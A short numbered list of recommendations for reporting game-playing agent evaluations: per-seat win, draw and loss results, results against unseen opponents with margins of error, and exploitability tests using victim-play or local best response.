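1. **Results from each seat.** The report should state the version of the rules, the number of games, and the wins, draws and losses from each seat. An agent that wins 90% of games from one seat and 50% from the other has the same average as one that wins 70% from both, but it has a different weakness.

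2. **Results against opponents that the agent did not meet in training.** The report should list each opponent separately and include margins of error. For example, Zhang and colleagues' agent averaged 54.76% against GPT-4 across six games. With 100 rounds of each game, the margin is up to 4 points, so the agent was probably better than GPT-4, but perhaps only slightly.

3. **Results against an agent trained to exploit the winner.** The developer should run victim-play against the winning agent and report how much computing power the attack used. For poker programs, *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (2016) describes a faster calculation called local best response. Both methods give a lower bound on exploitability, so if an attack fails, a stronger one may still succeed.
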